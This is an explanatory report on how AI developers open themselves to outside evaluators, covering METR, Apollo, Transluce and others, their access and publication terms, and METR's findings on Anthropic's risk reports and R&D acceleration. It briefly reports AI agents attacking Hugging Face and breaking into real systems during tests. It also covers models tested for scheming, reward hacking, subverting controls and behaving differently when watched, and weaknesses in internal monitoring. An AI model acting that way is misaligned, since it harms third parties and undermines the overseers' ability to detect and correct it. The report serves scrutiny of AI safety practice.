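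Musk also said that if a company released a model after a competitor had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". That liability would give horizontal oversight some of the consequences it usually lacks. But Ehsan points out that it also gives companies a reason to refuse testing, since those that agree create a written record of known risks that the others don't have. A rule that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage.

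### Why a rival might be a bad one

The 2025 exercise was reciprocal, an arrangement American accountants banned in their own peer reviews, presumably because two firms that review each other can trade leniency or punish harshness. A developer can also cut off a rival's API access, as Anthropic did to OpenAI shortly after the tests. Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. The episode shows how easily an ordinary business dispute could end an audit, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was retaliating for bad results, because the stated reason was commercial.

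Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Ehsan argues that a rival is the company best able to exploit knowledge of a model's weaknesses. A rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). The proposed ban on keeping data would have made this harder, but it could also have left nobody with the records needed to check a disputed finding. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that developers already worry that independent evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to competitors, and have discussed barring those evaluators from working at two companies at once. A developer with that worry is unlikely to let a competitor audit it directly.

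Competition law adds to the uncertainty. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on which kinds of cooperation between competitors they would leave alone. They asked for views on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one when the blog post *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared that year. Anthropic has said clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how AI companies can work together on safety standards.

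The same post warns that helping to set a safety threshold gives a company influence over when its competitors can release their models. This objection applies more strongly to joint release rules than to the 2025 exercise, in which each company tested products already on sale and made its own decisions afterwards. Two companies that only publish each other's faults probably face little legal risk.

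Rivals may also share an interest in avoiding regulation, as the accounting firms did when they set up peer review to head off government inspectors. Ehsan suggests that two dominant AI companies could end up certifying each other, which would keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer. Publicly, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed an industry-wide standards body and a formal process for reporting serious incidents to the government. That counts against the suspicion that rivals want to avoid regulation, but a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer that its rival not publish something alarming while legislators decide how strict to be.

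Developers tend to design tests around their own models. OpenAI had built almost all of its scheming scenarios to catch its smaller reasoning models, and some of its other tests reused prompts that people had found by attacking particular models. Anthropic used software designed for Claude, which probably explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Both companies acknowledged these problems and warned against exact comparisons. An unfamiliar model can look worse than it is because it handles the software badly, or better because nobody has yet found the prompts that make it misbehave. A shared set of tests would make comparisons fairer but would lose some of the variety that makes a rival useful as an auditor.

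## What may outside evaluators see and publish at AI companies?

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, neither reported looking at the other's internal records. In the autumn of 2026, both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six people from METR roughly the access that its own risk staff have, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on narrower terms, which many AI safety researchers think fall well short of what its chief executive had promised.

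### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its public release. That is often too late, as Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can cause harm earlier, while only the developer's staff are using it. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all internal use of its models. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught them.

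On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to bringing independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, followed on 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant clause as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A pledge in those words doesn't specify what the auditors may see or publish. A company could arguably keep such a pledge by hiring a firm to check one narrow procedure and report in private.

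Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators or published the terms of any contract with them by late November, so the comparison below covers two companies.

### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced its arrangements for outside evaluators on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes the three tiers of access the company is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in that tier so far.

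Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. These conversations may prove as valuable as the laptops, because an outsider with access to thousands of documents still needs someone to explain which ones matter.

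Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, chiefly customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models (their "architecture"). METR can then tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal, as long as it does not reveal the information itself. CNA and UA.News describe these categories as grounds for redaction, but NDTV reports that METR cannot see the material at all. The difference matters most for model architecture, because an evaluator must see a fault there before it can warn readers that something is missing from its report.

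A few days before these terms were announced, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

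SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has a much smaller role in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish the result. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after this review. A general right to withhold approval means Anthropic could also block criticism that would endanger nobody. There is a case for caution with this subject, but narrow redactions of the kind METR accepted would deal with the dangerous details just as well.

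Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work in similarly close daily contact with the institution they oversee. But a bank cannot turn its examiners away or choose who they are, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Examiners at the New York Fed became deferential even though they had legal authority, so METR could be at least as exposed to pressure to defer. METR does have the advantage that it will publish its findings, while bank examiners generally keep theirs confidential.

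Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, made a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI developer, because employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and whatever the team has no time to read goes unreviewed. He is right that six is a small number, but where they choose to look will probably matter more than how much they read. The team is also a large improvement on some of the oversight in other fields. If METR's staff work full time, they will together spend more hours on Anthropic in a week than a typical Dutch board member spent on an agency in a year.

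### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI gave each evaluator its own task and terms. All four agreements, which it announced on 16 November, concern how its models behave during training or internal use and how well its tests and safeguards work.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If all six work full time, they will spend about 520 working days in total, compared with at most 18 in total for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

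Apollo can examine training data, code, records of flagged behaviour and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). Its access covers only agreed questions, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch).

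The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo must inform the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication condition from Apollo's summary.

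Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the system's records and publish what it found. If the records were outside its agreed access, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI could decline, and Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and that this limited its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But it gives the developer control over the evidence that is hardest to find in documents. A stricter version would have hampered the regulator at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, which relied on what engineers told it.

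Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to judge whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. OpenAI must approve each team member. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' unedited written reasoning. It will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents explaining why OpenAI considers its systems safe. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

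Transluce controls the text of its report, but it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI has not released. This is a serious restriction because the public can test released models to some extent but has no independent way to learn about internal ones. Much of the case for embedded evaluators was that harm can begin with internal models.

The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's full findings, including any parts redacted before publication, and can question management about them. Transluce can also appeal to the committee about access or redactions, with or without going to OpenAI's executives first. INPO made more progress at Peach Bottom once it went to the company's board. It is unclear whether the committee will press OpenAI's managers in the same way.

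METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It can query checkpoints from that run and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within these limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would evaluate the monitors. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

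Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI described its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the work, ITPro reported, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. The work could make the models safer, but a company that mainly helps the developer's engineers provides little scrutiny on anyone else's behalf.

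### The terms side by side

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Who sets the scope | Who approves staff | Employee contact | Right to publish | Dispute route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk staff | Apparently METR, within a broad remit | Unclear | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed; narrow redactions | METR can contest redactions in public |
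| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | A narrow agreed task | Unclear | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records | Agreed questions, models and periods | Unclear | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, with redactions; attestation rule for employees' statements | Apollo can explain refusals and redactions in public |
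| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | An agreed topic; OpenAI rules on further requests | OpenAI | People OpenAI approves | Controls its text, with redactions; nothing on unreleased models | Executives and the board's safety committee |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | METR, within a run and limits agreed with OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
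| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Unclear | Works closely with OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings | Unclear |

Apollo, Transluce and, in its work at Anthropic, METR can all tell readers when a redaction has weakened a report. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. The right is useful, but how much readers learn from such a notice depends on how often the developer redacts harmless material.

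Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 100 reports contain evidence of a serious fault. The developer redacts that evidence from 18 of them and redacts ordinary trade secrets from 48 of the other 80. When readers see a redaction notice, the chance that it hides evidence of a serious fault is 18 in 66, or 27%, only slightly above the 20% they would have assumed without the notice. If narrow redaction rules cut the harmless redactions from 48 to 8, the chance rises to 18 in 26, or 69%, and the notice becomes a useful warning. Such rules should also prevent many of the 18 removals, which would help readers more directly.

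Anthropic's short list of categories is better than OpenAI's terms on this count. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. OpenAI might make such requests sparingly, but the wording does not require it to.

### How much assurance the contracts can give

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. The levels offer a way to compare these arrangements. The costs in the table are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

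| Level | Typical length | What the auditor works with | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to a model, a few internal documents and the company's word | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Partial access to models' internals, logs, safety documents and interviews across the company | Faults in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
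| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on computer hardware and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might report that it tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor might report that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own rules before releasing the model. The level 2 report is much more useful to someone who suspects the company of carelessness. Neither report would satisfy someone who suspects fraud, since auditors at both levels assume that the company is not actively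 deceiving them.

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. Nobody has officially assigned levels to the new contracts, so the levels given below are judgements.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic fits level 2 best. METR's staff can compare what the company writes with what its employees do, and they can study incidents and safety practices as well as models. Level 3 would require authority to examine any system or decision, several accredited auditors, and full access to every model. The arrangement excludes architectural details, which seems to rule out full access.

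Apollo's project falls between levels 1 and 2. Its four months of access to training records and unreleased models exceed what level 1 requires, but level 2 auditors interview people across safety, security, policy and product teams, and Apollo can speak only to people OpenAI selects. Transluce's project is closer to level 1 because it is limited to six weeks, although the safety documents it will see are typical of level 2. METR's work at OpenAI is harder to place because it could reach level 2 for one training run while revealing little about the rest of the company. SecureBio's review is at level 1 or below. Goodfire's work does not really belong on the scale because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers, not to verify the company's claims for outsiders.

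These access levels set only the maximum depth of an audit. An evaluator with level 2 access that reads only what the developer recommends has carried out a level 1 audit at best.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman had promised employee-like access, but within two days of the November announcement, critics said OpenAI had not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. This was an important gap because employees learn about their company largely through such conversations. Even Transluce, which had agreed to the terms, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level access.

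Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they were important for assessing safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, and that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations. It expected to work more closely with evaluators over time and help establish best practice. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

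Embedded evaluation is new and has no agreed set of rules, which can explain why OpenAI began with a pilot. But OpenAI had existing work to draw on. Anthropic had announced a working example a month earlier, METR had published proposals, and Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, an existing standard for how evaluators should work. OpenAI's pilot offers selected records and pre-approved conversations, which is less than employee-like access.

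Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the new agreements support OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, as the company says, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He worries that the company is quietly replacing that stronger promise with the weaker accord commitments, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. His assessment seems about right, since the terms are a real improvement on testing a finished model from outside but, as of November, did not fulfill Altman's pledge.

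### Employees who talked to evaluators

Contracts only partly determine whether employees speak frankly to evaluators. Around the beginning of October 2026, while still negotiating with outside evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them said the company had objected to their contact with such groups.

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni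 said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking anything and called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang did not make the same specific claim about her own dismissal, but warned that employees who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

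OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's full statement, which said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had acknowledged in an open letter, but it did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

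Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has published evidence that would settle it. An employee assigned to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company had forbidden. A company can also use a vague confidentiality rule to remove someone whose candour it dislikes. In either case, if the remaining staff do not know what their colleagues did wrong, their safest course could be to tell evaluators as little as possible.

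The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was still among the four evaluators that OpenAI named in November. OpenAI's new rules may protect the employees it has approved to speak to Apollo, because they now have explicit permission, but everyone else has a fairly clear reason to stay quiet.

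## What have outside evaluators found, and what changed?

Outside evaluators have found mistakes in Anthropic's risk reports, weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and faster progress at Anthropic than the company had publicly acknowledged. It is much harder to find a case where their work changed how a company trains or releases its models.

Most of the public evidence comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks five times between October 2025 and November 2026. METR's access grew over that period, though not steadily.

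### The early reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions. METR agreed that the risk was low and recommended improvements. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the original version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that Anthropic had sent on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

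The review of May 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) thought the survey had too few people and badly framed questions, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each answer is 6% of the total. METR added that the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

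METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. This is useful to know because a company that reaches the right answer by a bad method can make a mistake when it uses the same method on its next model.

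METR then wrote an updated review covering the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. So both the March and May reviews seem to have improved a document, but neither could have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

### Two levels of access to one risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed the chapters on misalignment and automated research under very different conditions, and published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

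| | Misalignment review (20 October) | Automated research review (5 November) | Acceleration assessment (5 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | Is the risk from automated research low, and had the models crossed a warning threshold? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? |
| Evidence | The internal version of the risk report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
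| Method | Checking the written argument | Checking the report's claims against internal data | Analysing benchmark scores, interviews and staff surveys |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information | Could redact non-public information |
| Conclusion | Low risk, with doubts about the methodology | Low risk, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Progress is about twice as fast as before |
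| Disagreement with Anthropic | Over its methods, not its rating | The public report understated the acceleration | Little over the pace, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence |

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their review "relatively lightweight" because they saw only the internal report. Reviewers with only that access can find gaps in the argument but have no independent way to check its factual premises.

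Anthropic didn't use its veto or redact anything. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The unused veto is only mildly reassuring, since readers might never have heard of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

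The work behind the November publications ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or roughly 140 working days. The team studied benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

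This access was deep but had limits. The Indian Express reported that METR said its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic denied a small number of its data requests. The project began before the embedded arrangement that Anthropic announced in October, and the company treats the two as separate.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they used to. It measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and compared two growth rates:

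acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before October 2025

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress, as measured by the index, was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. To illustrate with invented figures, an index that had been rising by 10 points a year would now be rising by 19.

The interval allows for chance variation under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

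METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project shared this view, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes disagreements within the team.

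Part of METR's estimate depends on models that outsiders could not have tested. Anthropic finished training an unreleased system, Model 2, in July, and Models 3 and 4 over the next three months. It had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators access to internal models and letting them publish the results, which Transluce's agreement with OpenAI forbids.

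### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI supplies 80% of the increase, and the causes simply add up, then without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

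Anthropic's staff thought AI was helping them much more than this. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain.

METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and one person's productivity is different from a company's rate of progress. Suppose a project takes 50 hours of work and 50 hours of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes an engineer 12 times as fast at the work but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes 50 ÷ 12 + 50, or about 54 hours, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. The polls could therefore be accurate and still be compatible with METR's estimate. They could also be badly exaggerated, as METR's earlier complaint about Anthropic's survey would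 suggest.

The interviews were more informative about how the work was changing. Staff told METR that AI mainly helped human researchers and did not yet do the research by itself, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms. It found no significant bottleneck, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. This is probably the least settled part of the assessment, and METR might have changed its mind again with a few more weeks.

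The estimate could also be wrong because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening, includes METR's warning that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

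### The warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In August the company publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

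The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the private report also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR did its own calculations with the private figures, one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

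METR was right about the wording. An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but nobody can measure a company's research speed precisely enough for the difference to matter. Anthropic's public statement was a defensible summary of its best guess, but it left out the company's doubt about whether it had crossed the threshold. The public learned of that doubt because an outsider had read both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold concerns the speed of research and is meant to give a warning before the worst dangers arrive. AI can double the speed of human researchers without being able to build its own successor.

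Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of the assessment and the company's policy. This was her own view in November, whereas METR's review concerned the models of mid-July. The measurements also don't match the policy exactly. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already giving Anthropic's researchers some help, so a doubling since then could be more than a doubling of the pace before AI assistance. But some of the increase has other causes, which would make the effect of AI smaller.

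Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to pin down, but he neither accepted nor disputed the finding about the threshold. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security.

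METR's finding came 113 days after the date it concerned. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models. If the company was moving at twice its old pace, it made more progress in those 113 days than it used to make in seven months. At that speed, an annual or even a quarterly audit could be badly out of date.

### The missing evidence

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR could list the important kinds of evidence that it was and was not able to discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but cannot judge how well it supports the conclusions.

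The loss is greater because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Another expert with the same material might reasonably have reached a different estimate. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Investors also accept a financial auditor's opinion without reading the working papers, but a public inspector can read them.

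Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

The safety argument for the redactions is serious, because if a particular training method explains much of the acceleration, a detailed public account of it could help every rival. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them safety alone would have justified. The company was planning to sell shares to the public that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That gave it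 another reason to guard its methods, though not an obvious reason to hide the acceleration itself, which some investors would welcome.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it announced for embedded evaluators in October. The narrower terms might not have helped much, because they also protect details of how Anthropic builds its models.

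The conclusions had some effect on informed readers even without the evidence. Mowshowitz reports that many people revised their expectations about AI progress. He also reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes the finding somewhat more believable than if it had confirmed what they already thought. Still, Anthropic had been reporting faster progress itself, including a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's main contribution was to confirm the trend independently and extend it to models the public had not seen.

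### What changed after the reviews

In the summer of 2026, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed them and that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes (CNA). METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for about three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. This is the clearest case of an outside evaluation leading to a change in a safeguard, but the evidence that the change worked comes from OpenAI.

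Preparing to share records with an outside evaluator led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and disclosed three incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. It also notified everyone affected.

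This benefit is easy to overlook because METR did not discover the incident. Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts eventually, but it says that preparing for METR led it to find them.

| Case | What changed | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic revised its written argument | METR read the revised draft |
| February report on automated research | METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text | METR reviewed the expected changes |
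| August misalignment chapter | No known change | — |
| Acceleration and the warning threshold | Anthropic promised its own analysis and new safety steps | Nobody at the time of the promise |
| Monitoring at OpenAI | OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses | Only OpenAI |
| Transcripts for METR | Anthropic found a fourth incident and widened its search | Only Anthropic |

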